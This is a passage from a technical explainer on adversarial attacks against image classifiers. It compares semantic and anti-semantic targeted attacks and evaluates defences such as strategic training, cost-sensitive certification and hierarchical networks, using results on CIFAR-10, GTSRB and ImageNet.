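### Why normally trained networks fall to both attacks

Now multiply both norms in the example by 50 and leave the gaps unchanged:

| Target | Logit gap | Norm | Distance | Distance in pixel levels (out of 255) |
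|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2 | 2,000 | 0.0006 | 0.15 |
| Truck | 4.8 | 4,000 | 0.0012 | 0.31 |

"Truck" is still twice as far away as "cat", but both are now well within reach, because the budget of 8/255 is 26 times the distance to "truck" and 52 times the distance to "cat". The two attacks get different results only if the budget lies between the two distances. In this example, that budget would be less than a third of one pixel level, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store.

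Scaling up a linear classifier would not have this effect, because the gaps would grow along with the norms. But the norm can grow while the gaps stay nearly the same, for example when two neighbouring pixels have large weights of opposite sign. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the two weights nearly cancel in most photographs. Both weights still add their full magnitude to the $L_1$ norm, and an attacker can exploit them by raising one pixel and lowering the other. Normal training uses only unchanged images, so it does little to discourage such weights.

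Adversarial training does discourage them. For a linear classifier, the lead that remains after the strongest attack toward $t$ is

$$f_y(x) - f_t(x) - \varepsilon\lVert w_y - w_t\rVert_1$$

Every unit of norm therefore lowers the lead by 0.031 at the usual budget. With the original norms, "dog" ends up only 0.05 behind "cat" and 2.3 ahead of "truck" for the dog photograph. With the larger norms, it ends up more than 60 behind "cat" and about 120 behind "truck". Training on perturbed images pushes the network towards smaller norms. This raises the distances to about the size of the budget, where the difference between labels begins to matter.

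This matches the CIFAR-10 results of Ehrenberg and colleagues, where the two attacks differed clearly only after adversarial training. Their three normally trained networks kept at most 0.2% accuracy under either attack. On GTSRB, normally trained networks kept slightly more accuracy, and the attacks already differed. ResNet18 kept 1.8% under the semantic attack and 4.3% under the anti-semantic one, and the vision transformer kept 2.8% and 6.4%. These percentages are small, and some of the images may have survived because the search failed, as it did for the VGG on the same data. Still, fewer images survived the semantic attack, as expected from the distances.

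If distance decides the outcome, adding a label that is out of reach should not make an opponent stronger. Ehrenberg and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. Against the hardest k-hot opponents in a large sample, accuracy fell as the number of wanted labels rose from one to three, but a fourth label did not lower it further. Accuracy fell much less against the easiest opponents as the number of labels rose. The networks had been trained against strategic opponents, which may have contributed to the pattern.

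Elsayed and colleagues changed the distance directly. Their training loss includes a penalty of

$$\max\{0,\; \gamma - \tilde d(i,y)\}$$

for a correctly labelled image whenever a wrong class $i$ is closer than a chosen margin $\gamma$. The networks trained this way withstood adversarial perturbations better than networks with conventional losses, by up to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet. This is an intervention, because the experimenters altered the distance and then measured robustness. On ImageNet, they applied the penalty only to the wrong class with the highest logit. Including more classes made training slower without improving the results, which suggests that most of the danger comes from the nearest label. The experiment doesn't test whether that label is usually one with a similar meaning.

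### From similar meanings to small distances

The distance formula contains only logits and gradients, so it can explain the strength of semantic attacks only if labels with related meanings tend to have small logit gaps. The obvious reason they would is that related things often look alike. Cats and dogs both have fur, eyes and four legs, so a feature that raises the logit for "dog" will often raise the logit for "cat" too. The network learns about the classes only from labelled photographs, so it can pick up a relation between meanings only if that relation is visible in the photographs.

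Much of the evidence for this link is correlational. Mopuri and colleagues observed that the labels a network ranks highest for an unchanged image are generally similar in appearance and meaning. Hou and colleagues plotted a normally trained network's internal representations of 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images and found those of cats and dogs close together. They used t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances, so the plot is suggestive at best. The correlation of −0.84 between same-category targets and accuracy is also consistent with the link. None of these studies changed how similar two classes are while holding everything else constant, so a third factor could be responsible. For example, animals might have smaller gaps because their photographs are harder to classify.

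Hou and colleagues intervened on the loss through reweighted training but left the classes unchanged. Their experiment shows that training can affect errors between similar classes, but it does not establish that similarity causes those errors.

#### Meaning against appearance

Categories based on meaning usually overlap with categories based on appearance, so the informative cases are those where the two differ. Mopuri and colleagues present two such cases from DeepFool attacks on GoogLeNet. One is brain coral and jackfruit, which have a Wu-Palmer similarity of 0.46, and the other is a pair with a similarity of 0.35. About half of all ImageNet label pairs score above 0.4, so brain coral and jackfruit are about as close in WordNet as two labels picked at random.

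The same two pairs had visual similarities of 0.23 and 0.17, measured as the cosine between GoogLeNet's weight vectors, which puts both in the top 5% of all pairs. In both cases, the new label already ranked second before the attack. If closeness depended on meaning, DeepFool should have found a closer label among the other sea creatures.

The background of a photograph can have the same effect. GoogLeNet confused yurts with alps, which have a visual similarity of 0.137. Mopuri and colleagues attribute this partly to the surrounding sky and landscape and partly to the shape of the yurt. "Eggnog" and "mixing bowl" have a similarity of 0.25, probably because almost every photograph of eggnog includes a bowl. In such cases the objects may have little in common, and the network has learned what tends to appear around them.

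These examples show that labels can be close without being related in meaning, but they don't show how often this happens. Mopuri and colleagues chose them by hand and say that such cases are not very common. The measure of visual similarity is also partly circular, because it comes from the weights of GoogLeNet, the network under attack, and nobody checked it against human judgments of whether the pictures look alike. The values agree closely across the four networks in the study, with an average variance of 0.0006 per pair. This suggests that the similarity comes from the photographs, which all four networks shared, rather than from chance in one training run. But most pairs have values near zero, so the small variance is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

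Device labels are the opposite case, related by use but often different in appearance. They stayed in their group under attack far less often than dog labels, which also supports appearance as the explanation. However, WordNet was about as useful as CLIP for picking easy targets on ImageNet, even though CLIP has learned from pictures and WordNet contains none. Most plausibly, appearance determines the distance, and meaning predicts appearance well for animals but less well for manufactured objects. The GTSRB results can't settle the question, because the signs were divided by shape, which is itself visual.

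A defender could find look-alikes missing from a category by computing the approximate distance from each class to every other class, averaged over some test images. The defender would need the network's gradients but wouldn't have to run an attack.

### Adding similar classes to a dataset

A stronger test is to change which classes the network must tell apart. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with RIVAL-10, a dataset of ImageNet photographs showing the same ten kinds of object as CIFAR-10. They used a language model to choose ten more ImageNet classes similar in meaning to the original ones and ten dissimilar ones. They then built classification tasks with five or ten added classes of either kind, keeping the network design and training procedure the same.

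Their main interest was in concept bottleneck models, which first predict attributes that a person can understand and then derive the label from those attributes. They tested each one alongside a standard classifier. The test images came from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers (the latent code) into a picture. They added random noise of limited length to this code, generated the picture again and checked whether the label had changed. The results for DenseNet-161, a standard image network, show how often it did:

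| Noise limit | Original 10 classes | 10 dissimilar classes added | 10 similar classes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00% | 0.03% | 1.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.00% | 0.10% | 3.39% |
| 0.3 | 0.09% | 0.12% | 6.68% |
| 0.5 | 0.10% | 0.18% | 9.07% |
| 0.8 | 0.16% | 0.29% | 8.51% |

At a noise limit of 0.3, the label changed 56 times as often with similar classes added as with dissimilar ones. Both tasks have 20 classes, so the number of labels can't explain the difference. Adding ten dissimilar classes had almost no effect. The concept bottleneck version of the network showed the same pattern, with 9.95% of labels changing in the similar task and 0.29% in the dissimilar one.

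Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with ResNet-50 and a different kind of perturbation. They switched each of a picture's 18 attributes on or off with a probability of 10%, repeated this 1,000 times and took the most common label. This label matched the original for all pictures when they had added five dissimilar classes, but for only 88.3% when they had added five similar ones. With ten added classes, it matched for 99.8% when the classes were dissimilar and 89.6% when they were similar. Adding five similar classes therefore lowered the match rate about as much as adding ten, as one would expect if only the nearest labels matter.

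These are the most direct results on the question because the experimenters chose the classes. The same paper contains a correlational comparison that is much harder to interpret. Noise of 0.3 changed 74.6% of ResNet-50's labels on a dataset of 200 bird species, but none on the original ten classes. This difference could arise because birds resemble one another more than trucks resemble dogs, or because the bird dataset has 20 times as many classes and used a different generator.

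The added-classes experiment doesn't fully explain semantic attacks, partly because its noise was random, whereas an attacker looks for the worst direction. This difference matters less for a linear classifier. Random noise of a fixed length changes the gap by an amount proportional to the Euclidean norm of the weight difference, and the label changes if that amount exceeds the gap, so the result depends on the same kind of ratio as the distance formula. For a curved boundary, the worst direction can be far more dangerous than a typical one.

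The noise also changed the latent code rather than the pixels directly, so it could alter what the picture shows. If it turned a truck into something more like a van, and "van" were one of the added classes, the new label might be right. Limiting pixel changes to 8/255 rules this out, because a person would still see the original object. Zhang and colleagues say that their tests don't replace attacks on pixels. They also counted only whether a label changed, so the additional changes were probably, but not certainly, to the new, similar classes.

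The experiment also doesn't separate meaning from appearance. The language model selected the classes by meaning, but Zhang and colleagues measured similarity by distances between a ResNet-50's internal features, which reflect appearance. The similar classes were probably similar in both respects. An experimenter could test the two separately by adding jackfruit, which looks like brain coral, to one copy of a dataset containing brain coral, and adding a sea creature that looks nothing like coral to another copy. After adversarially training a network on each copy, a pixel attack on both networks would show which addition makes coral easier to attack.

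## Training against the hard and the easy set

Adversarial training trains a network on perturbations toward any wrong label the attacker can reach. Ehrenberg and colleagues propose an alternative, strategic training, in which the defender trains only on perturbations toward the labels that a chosen opponent wants.

### The objective and one training step

The defender starts from an opponent set $\mathcal{U}$, which holds every utility matrix that seems possible, and looks for the parameters that do best against the worst opponent in it:

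$$\min_\theta \; \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta_u, y)\right]$$

The perturbation $\delta_u$ maximises the gain of opponent $u$ rather than the defender's loss. If the set of opponents contains every possible matrix, strategic training becomes adversarial training. If it contains all semantic opponents, $u^{\text{sem}}$ covers them, so the defender can train against that matrix alone instead of maximising over opponents. Likewise, if it contains all anti-semantic opponents, the defender can train against $u^{\text{a-sem}}$ alone.

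One training step then runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images with their true labels.
2. For each image, look up the row of its true class in the matrix and collect the wanted labels in $T$.
3. Run 7 steps of projected gradient descent toward whichever label in $T$ currently has the highest probability.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their true labels, and update the network's parameters.

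With either set of opponents, the network is trained to classify noisy images of dogs as "dog". The noise pushes the images toward "cat" or "horse" when the opponents are semantic, and toward "truck" or "ship" when they are anti-semantic.

Ehrenberg and colleagues also choose 10% of the targets at random to keep training stable. If these are spread evenly over CIFAR-10's nine wrong labels, about 5% of the training images carry noise toward a label the opponent wouldn't target, so the network also gets a little training against the other opponent.

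For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, one pass through the data took 144 seconds, compared with 85 for adversarial training. Both methods use a 7-step search, so the 69% increase in time probably comes from handling the targets. Only training is slower, since the finished network runs at the same speed.

### How much the training gained

Ehrenberg and colleagues tested the method with VGG, ResNet18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. It generally gave higher accuracy than adversarial training against the expected opponent, and usually on clean images too. The gains varied with the opponent, as the results for VGG on CIFAR-10 show.

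To compare gains that start from different levels, they use the deflection rate, which divides the gain in strategic accuracy by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{deflection rate} = \frac{\text{acc}_u(\text{strategic}) - \text{acc}_u(\text{adversarial})}{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(\text{normal}) - \text{acc}_u(\text{adversarial})}$$

The training method is in brackets. The ceiling is the clean accuracy of a normally trained network, which a defence would match if it cancelled the attack without reducing accuracy on clean images.

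| VGG on CIFAR-10 | Easy set (anti-semantic) | Hard set (semantic) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after adversarial training | 56.8% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy after strategic training | 69.8% | 50.9% |
| Ceiling | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Gain | 13.0 points | 4.5 points |
| Largest gain possible | 32.4 points | 42.8 points |
| Deflection rate | about 40% | about 11% |

The hard set had more room for improvement, but strategic training achieved a smaller share of the possible gain there. These shares somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because both are measured against the same ceiling of 89.2%, which no defence is likely to approach against semantic opponents. But the gain in points was also nearly three times as large for the easy set.

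The general pattern has exceptions. ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 gained no clean accuracy from training against semantic opponents. VGG on CIFAR-100 showed no gain in the anti-semantic setting, which isn't surprising because this opponent accepts all but four of the wrong labels. For ResNet18 on GTSRB, the training runs used different batch sizes. Batch size can itself change accuracy, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent.

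All these results come from one research group, and there seems to be no independent replication so far. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) cites the work among other research on strategic behaviour but doesn't test the defence.

### Why the easy set leaves more to gain

Ordinary adversarial training already trains a network mostly against semantic attacks. When Ma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with untargeted PGD, 75.6% of the wrong labels were in the same category as the correct label. Switching to a purely semantic attack therefore changes little of the training noise, while switching to an anti-semantic attack replaces most of it.

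The VGG figures also show that blocking the attack can't fully explain the gain from strategic training. After adversarial training, this network labelled 67.7% of unchanged images correctly, and the anti-semantic attack lowered its accuracy by 10.9 points. A perfect defence against that attack could have added at most 10.9 points, but strategic training added 13.0. At least 2.1 points must have come from images that the adversarially trained network got wrong without any attack.

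The linear classifier from the last section suggests where those points come from. Adversarial training tries to keep the true label ahead of every wrong label after the strongest attack, while strategic training does this only for the labels in $T$. Noise of 8/255 can imitate some of the fine details that distinguish a dog from a cat. Training against "cat" makes the network rely less on those details, so the network confuses more dogs with cats in unchanged photographs. The differences between a dog and a truck are mostly larger than the noise, so training against "truck" should cause fewer errors on unchanged photographs.

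The errors on clean images fit this account. Ma and colleagues found that 83.8% of their adversarially trained network's mistakes on unchanged CIFAR-10 images were predictions of another class in the same category. Training that ignores same-category labels puts less pressure on the network where most of these mistakes occur. Training against semantic opponents keeps that pressure, which may be why ResNet18 gained no clean accuracy. However, the normally trained network made an even larger share of its mistakes within the category (84.5%), so adversarial training didn't cause this concentration.

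### Accuracy that rises under attack

Ehrenberg and colleagues also trained networks against 1-hot opponents, which aim for a single label for each true class. On CIFAR-100, ResNet18 oddly labelled more attacked images correctly (76.4%) than unchanged ones (53.9%). An attack should never raise accuracy, because the opponent can always leave the image alone. The gap of 22.5 points means that at least 2,250 of the 10,000 test images were misclassified before the attack and classified correctly after it, which is about half of the network's errors on unchanged images.

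Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, describe an effect that could cause this, which they call label leaking. They trained an ImageNet network on images perturbed by the one-step attack FGSM, and it became much more accurate on such images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its noise, and they believe the network learned to recognise the resulting pattern. They define an image's label as leaked if the network classifies the image correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when it doesn't.

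A 1-hot opponent gives a network an even simpler pattern to learn. If the opponent targets the label "bus" only for apples, any trace of "bus" in the noise means the picture shows an apple. If each class's target is chosen at random, on average only about one other class shares it, so a network that can identify the target from the noise can narrow 100 classes down to about two. The 10% of random targets would make this pattern less reliable but would not remove it.

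This explanation is an inference and does not come from Ehrenberg and colleagues. There is also evidence against it. Kurakin and colleagues report that the effect vanishes with multi-step attacks, presumably because their noise is less predictable, and Ehrenberg and colleagues used multi-step attacks in both training and testing. However, the multi-step attacks that Kurakin and colleagues used had no fixed target for each true class, so they offered no such code. Kurakin and colleagues also got no benefit from training on multi-step attacks, so their results don't show what a network would learn from them when the training works.

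*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones even when the one-step attack had no access to the true labels, which suggests another mechanism. For small perturbations, the gradients at the clean and perturbed images were slightly negatively correlated, so a step meant to raise the loss could lower it. A multi-step attack should be less affected because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

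Two tests would help to settle the matter:

- **Hide the true label.** Choose the target from the row of the label that the network gives the clean image. For the 46.1% of images that it gets wrong, the noise then no longer points to the true class. If accuracy falls back to about 53.9% or below, the true label was leaking.
- **Swap the noise.** Take a photograph of an apple and aim the noise at the label that the opponent wants for beds, say "lamp". An ordinary failure would produce "lamp", and a robust network would answer "apple". If the answer is often "bed", the network is reading the noise.

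Without further tests, the network's 76.4% accuracy on attacked images is a poor measure of its robustness. The network is right only 53.9% of the time on unchanged images, so an attacker who noticed this would submit those instead. Testers can account for this by counting an image as an error if the network mislabels either the unchanged or the attacked version.

The two main sets should also be checked for leaked labels. On CIFAR-10, the full anti-semantic opponent pushes only animals toward vehicle labels, so a defence can infer from noise toward "truck" that the picture shows an animal. A leak can inflate a result without lifting accuracy above the level on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 images with an older network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Nobody had noticed them because the attack caused many more errors.

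### Guarantees from a cost matrix

Strategic training was not the first defence to treat errors differently. Xiao Zhang and David Evans, in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, start from a cost matrix $C$ and train for guarantees instead of resistance to a particular attack. For each image and each wrong label, they compute a number $J$, a lower bound on the true label's lead over that label under any perturbation within the budget. If $J$ is at least zero for every label with a cost, no attacker within the budget can produce a costly error on that image. Their training loss adds the following term to the usual loss on clean images:

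$$\alpha \log\Big(1 + \sum_{y'} C(y,y')\, e^{-J(x,y,y')}\Big)$$

If one label has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, a guaranteed lead of 3 adds 0.05 to the loss (before the factor $\alpha$), while a bound of −3 adds 3.05. Labels with weight 0 add nothing. The defender sets $\alpha$ to balance clean accuracy and protection.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans used the same split into animals and vehicles, with a budget of 2/255. They compared each cost-sensitive network with one they had trained for guarantees against all errors. That network mislabelled 31.8% of clean images.

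| Errors that count | No guarantee, general defence | No guarantee, cost-sensitive | Clean error, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal to vehicle | 16.7% | 7.4% | 26.7% |
| Vehicle to animal | 12.1% | 8.0% | 27.6% |
| Cat to plane | 9.3% | 2.6% | 28.6% |
| Frog to bird | 19.9% | 1.2% | 27.9% |
| Dog to anything | 57.2% | 28.9% | 30.7% |

The animal and vehicle rows together cover the anti-semantic opponent, and both show a clear gain and fewer clean errors. The lower clean error may not come entirely from the matrix, because the general defence had no separate term for clean images and no $\alpha$ to tune, and so had fewer ways to protect clean accuracy.

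Turning a frog into a bird is a semantic error, yet it shows the largest relative gain. When only one wrong label is penalized, training can push the frog images that the classifier is unsure about to another wrong label, such as "deer", which doesn't count as an error here. Strategic accuracy would count it, so the two measures aren't comparable. Still, the result suggests that the small gain for VGG applies to the full semantic set and may not hold against an opponent with a narrower set of semantic targets. On MNIST, Zhang and Evans reduced the penalized errors by 30% to 90%, generally by more when the matrix had few entries.

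The price of these guarantees is scale. Zhang and Evans worked with small networks and describe their models as toys. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, published at a machine learning conference in 2025, extends the idea to deep ResNets and medical images. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and outputs the most common label. If $p_y$ is the share of copies labelled correctly and $p_k$ the share labelled $k$, nobody can produce a wanted label with a perturbation of Euclidean length below

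$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{k \in T} p_k\big)\Big]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the network labels 70% of the noisy dogs "dog", 25% "cat" and 1% "truck", its most common vehicle label. The guarantee against semantic opponents extends to 0.30, the same as against an untargeted attacker. Against anti-semantic opponents, it extends to 0.71. The network is the same in both cases, so knowing the opponent more than doubles the guarantee before any special training. In practice, the tester has to estimate the shares from a limited number of copies, which makes the certified distance somewhat smaller.

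The paper also trains networks to increase this distance for the costly errors, and reports better guarantees than earlier methods with overall accuracy largely unchanged. These guarantees apply to perturbations measured by Euclidean length, so they don't translate directly into protection against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

### A separate network for each category

Ma and colleagues change the structure of the classifier to defend against errors that put an image in the wrong category. Their hierarchical network (HAR) uses one network to pick the category and a separate network for each category to pick the class within it. The final probability of a class is the probability of its category multiplied by the probability of the class within that category. If the first network gives "animal" 0.9 and the animal network gives "dog" 0.7, the final probability of "dog" is 0.63. The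 defender trains each network separately with an ordinary robust training method, so the defence needs a list of categories but no utility matrix.

They tried it with adversarial training and with TRADES, which trains on clean images and adds a penalty when a perturbation changes the network's output. The last column gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that survived attacks aimed at every outside label in turn.

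| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Untargeted attack | Outside labels, one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, adversarial | 84.3% | 47.7% | 72.0% |
| HAR, adversarial | 79.8% | 43.8% | 79.5% |
| Single, TRADES | 79.7% | 48.9% | 79.8% |
| HAR, TRADES | 77.8% | 46.8% | 81.2% |

With adversarial training, the hierarchy gained 7.5 points against outside labels but lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy. A single network trained with TRADES did just as well without being given the categories. On CIFAR-100, the hierarchy's advantage over the single adversarially trained network was 0.4 points under the strongest attack. Ma and colleagues call this significant, but it amounts to four of the 1,000 images they tested. This hierarchy had about four times as many parameters as the single network. On a subset with 25 classes, a hierarchy gained more than ten points with either training method.

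Two of their other experiments are more relevant to strategic training. In one, they trained a CIFAR-100 network on noise aimed at random outside labels, which is much like training against the easy set. This network did worse under the one-by-one attack than one given ordinary adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was six points higher, at 64.7%. Most of the 95 outside labels are probably too far away to produce a useful training image. Strategic training aims at the most likely wanted label, which should make its training attacks stronger.

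The other experiment added to adversarial training a second loss term that penalises probability outside the right category. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of labels in the right category under an untargeted attack from 84.1% to 87.4%. But under the one-by-one attack, which tries each wanted label in turn, the survival rate fell from 77.4% to 22.3%. The 13-point gain for VGG on the easy set was measured without the one-by-one attack, so it needs to be tested against that attack too.

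### Training for milder mistakes

In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022) used the same kind of noise for a different purpose. They wanted a network's remaining mistakes to be mild, so that a household robot, for example, would put a place mat in the dishwasher rather than a phone. They trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 with noise aimed at a class chosen at random from the five closest to the true one in WordNet, and kept the true label. This is nearly the same procedure as strategic training against semantic opponents. Their method and untargeted adversarial training both took about ten minutes per pass through the data, so aiming at chosen labels doesn't have to take extra time.

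Networks trained only against the labels that would count as mild mistakes did not make milder mistakes than a normally trained network, with either a small or a large budget. A defender should expect this, because the training teaches the network to resist exactly those labels.

Abreu and colleagues then changed the training labels so that a ship with noise toward "automobile" counted as half ship and half automobile, which helped slightly. Adding 100 passes of normal training afterward gave the best results, but even then the advantage appeared only on degraded images. They tested 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur or a change of contrast. At the strongest level, the network made milder mistakes than the normally trained one on 15 of them. At the weakest level, the normally trained network was the best of those tested on 11. Training with half-and-half labels also encourages the errors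 that a semantic opponent wants, so this version does not defend against one.

Abreu and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training made mistakes considerably more severe. Ma and colleagues' counts only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the share of errors within the category under attack from 80.0% to 75.6%, but on CIFAR-100, the dataset that Abreu and colleagues used, it raised the share from 36.8% to 39.1%. The two groups used different budgets and measured them differently, which may explain the disagreement.

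## What happens if the opponent was misjudged

Strategic training protects a network against attacks that aim for the labels the defender expects the opponent to want. But the defender may misjudge the opponent, or the opponent may learn which labels the training ignored and aim for those.

### An attacker who knows the gap

Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by attacking each strategically trained VGG with the opponent it was not trained for. The table also includes results against the expected opponent.

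| VGG trained against | Accuracy under semantic attack | Accuracy under anti-semantic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label (adversarial training) | 46.4% | 56.8% |
| Semantic opponents | 50.9% | 48.5% |
| Anti-semantic opponents | 23.8% | 69.8% |

A network prepared for semantic opponents is 8.3 points less accurate than an adversarially trained one if the opponent turns out to be anti-semantic. The opposite mistake lowers accuracy by 22.6 points. Against an attacker who accepts any label, the network prepared for anti-semantic opponents is at most 23.8% accurate, compared with about 39% for adversarial training.

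A likely reason for the asymmetry is that faint noise can imitate the details that separate a dog from a cat, but not the large differences between a dog and a truck. A network that trains only against labels such as "truck" can rely on the fine details. One that trains only against labels such as "cat" doesn't have to resist attacks toward "truck", but it will probably rely on some of the large differences anyway. The random targets in strategic training can't explain the asymmetry, because they gave both networks about the same small amount of training against the neglected labels.

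It would be easy to conclude that betting on an anti-semantic opponent requires much more confidence. For a defender who wants the highest expected accuracy and is sure that the opponent is one of the two, a narrow defence beats adversarial training if the probability $q$ that the guess is right satisfies

$$q > \frac{\text{loss if wrong}}{\text{gain if right} + \text{loss if wrong}}$$

The bet for semantic opponents requires a confidence of 8.3 / (4.5 + 8.3), or 65%, and the bet for anti-semantic opponents requires 22.6 / (13.0 + 22.6), or 63%. These thresholds are almost the same, but the possible gain and loss are both nearly three times as large for the anti-semantic bet. A defender who can't tolerate a bad outcome should therefore avoid that bet even at favourable odds.

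Training against semantic opponents has the highest worst-case accuracy in the table, at 48.5% compared with 46.4% for adversarial training. That would make it the cautious choice against an attacker who must be semantic on every image or anti-semantic on every image. If the attacker can instead pick whichever label works on each image, the relevant figure is accuracy under the untargeted attack.

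These losses occur only if the attacker can use the neglected labels. Someone who wants to avoid detection gains nothing by getting a dog classified as a truck, even if it is easy. But a saboteur with white-box access can find the gap by running both attacks on a copy of the network, so keeping the training method secret would not help much.

In theory, even a slightly wrong guess about the opponent can also make a classifier fail badly. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies people who alter their own data to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. The classifier's designer has to guess how costly each alteration is for them. For linear classifiers with two labels, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that if the guess is wrong at all, there are data on which a classifier that is perfect under the guessed cost does no better than chance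 under the true one. Swapping the guessed and true costs can also change the error rate from 10% to 90%.

The proof uses data constructed to be as unfavourable as possible, and its designer is unsure of the cost of a change rather than the label people want, so it is only an analogy for the VGG results. But the advice that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld draw from it still applies, which is to prepare for a set of possibilities broad enough to contain the true one but no larger than necessary.

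### Hedging the guess

A defender can also act on a guess without relying on it completely. In the hedged version of strategic training, the network trains against the assumed opponent $u$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and against a random other opponent $u'$ with probability $\varepsilon$. (Here $\varepsilon$ is a probability, not the perturbation budget.) The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\theta, x+\delta_u, y) + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{u'}\,L(\theta, x+\delta_{u'}, y)\Big]$$

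Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives ordinary strategic training, while at $\varepsilon = 1$ the guess has no influence. Training with $\varepsilon = 1$ still differs somewhat from adversarial training, because a random 1-hot opponent often wants a label it can't reach, while an untargeted attack tends toward the labels that are easiest to reach.

Averaging gives little weight to a rare but dangerous opponent, whereas the minimax objective optimizes against the worst opponent in the set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a similar compromise for perturbations, called "probabilistic robustness", in which a network must withstand perturbations with high probability instead of in the worst case. This takes considerably less computation than adversarial training.

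Ehrenberg and colleagues tested hedging on the easiest and hardest 1-hot opponents. For the easiest, knowing only the opponent's type (semantic or anti-semantic) removed much of the risk of a wrong guess. This helps defenders, who are more likely to know the type than the exact label.

A small calculation suggests why knowing the opponent's type helps. Suppose the defender expects an opponent who wants dogs labelled "truck" and sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. If the random opponents can want any of the nine wrong labels, "truck" is the target for about 82% of the dog images and each other wrong label for about 2%. If the defender knows that the opponent is anti-semantic, the random part covers only the four vehicles. "Truck" then gets 85% and the other three vehicles get 5% each, more than twice as much as before. The network is also not trained to resist "cat", and that kind of training tends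 to reduce accuracy on clean images the most.

There is less reason to expect this for the hardest opponent, which mostly wants labels in the true category. Knowing that this opponent is semantic rules out only labels that were harder to reach anyway.

The 10% of random targets in standard strategic training already works as a small hedge, but the VGG trained against anti-semantic opponents still kept only 23.8% accuracy under the semantic attack. If a semantic opponent is a real possibility, $\varepsilon$ needs to be large enough to provide a stronger hedge than this.

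### Opponents who rank their targets

An opponent may also want several labels but prefer some of them. For a photograph of a cat, for example, "truck" might be worth 3 to the opponent and "dog" 1. Ehrenberg and colleagues use a sequential attack for such an opponent, which tries the most valuable label first and moves on to the next if that fails. One network kept 64.8% accuracy when the preferred label was the easy one to reach but only 54.7% when it was the difficult one, probably because of noise left over from failed attempts.

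When the opponent preferred the difficult label, training on the sequential attack led to 57.4% accuracy. Adversarial training, which uses no information about the opponent, reached 59.6%. The best result, 60.6%, came from sequential training with an untargeted attack as the fallback for failed attempts. Attempts at a difficult label probably fail often during training too, so without the fallback, much of the noise the network trains on is unlikely to cause misclassification. The one-point lead over adversarial training is so small that a second training run might reverse it. Knowing the exact ranking therefore helped very little here, and only in combination with the untargeted attack.

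Accuracy is also an incomplete measure for ranked opponents. An attacker who makes the classifier output "truck" on 10% of the cat images and "dog" on another 20% gains an average of 0.5 per image, while one who gets "dog" on 30% gains only 0.3. Accuracy is 70% in both cases, so a defender who expects a ranked opponent should also calculate the average gain.

### Learning the wanted labels from past attacks

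A defender with records of earlier attacks may not need to guess which labels the opponent wants. Ehrenberg and colleagues identified the target in 100% of cases from the predictions of a normally trained network, because an attacker who aims at "truck" nearly always gets "truck". They identified it for only 54.2% of the attacks by 1-hot opponents when they used the predictions of a robust network. Many attacks on a robust network end at some other label, so the better the defence works, the less a defender can learn from the network's errors. They could still identify the target in 100% of cases from the perturbations themselves, even though many of the attacks had failed.

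For the robust network, Ehrenberg and colleagues also report recovering 90.0% of the entries in the utility matrix. Combining many attacks should work better than reading each one separately. However, a 1-hot matrix for CIFAR-10 has 90 zeros among its 100 entries, so if the zeros count toward the score, an all-zero matrix would also score 90%.

The experiment also favored the defender by assuming that it knows how many labels the opponent wants and has the original image. Without the original, the defender can't find the perturbation by subtraction. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, treat recovering the perturbation as a hard problem in its own right. A denoising method can restore the picture well and still lose the part of the perturbation that affected the label, which the defender needs.

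*Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) reports a similar obstacle for the easier task of identifying which algorithm an attacker used. Classifying the true perturbations worked, but classifying the attacked images worked only when the perturbations were large. Predictions from a normally trained network don't have this problem, but the defender can only collect them by running an unprotected network while attacks on it succeed.

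Public records are unlikely to give a defender enough data to estimate an attacker's utility matrix, which would require many pairs of true and wrong labels from the same attacker. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a community archive of harms involving AI, had 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026. Its entries describe, for instance, the system involved and the technology it used. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that reporting to this database and a similar one, AIAAIC, is voluntary and carries no incentive. A company whose classifier was successfully attacked has little reason to publish the details.

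#### An attacker who leaves false evidence

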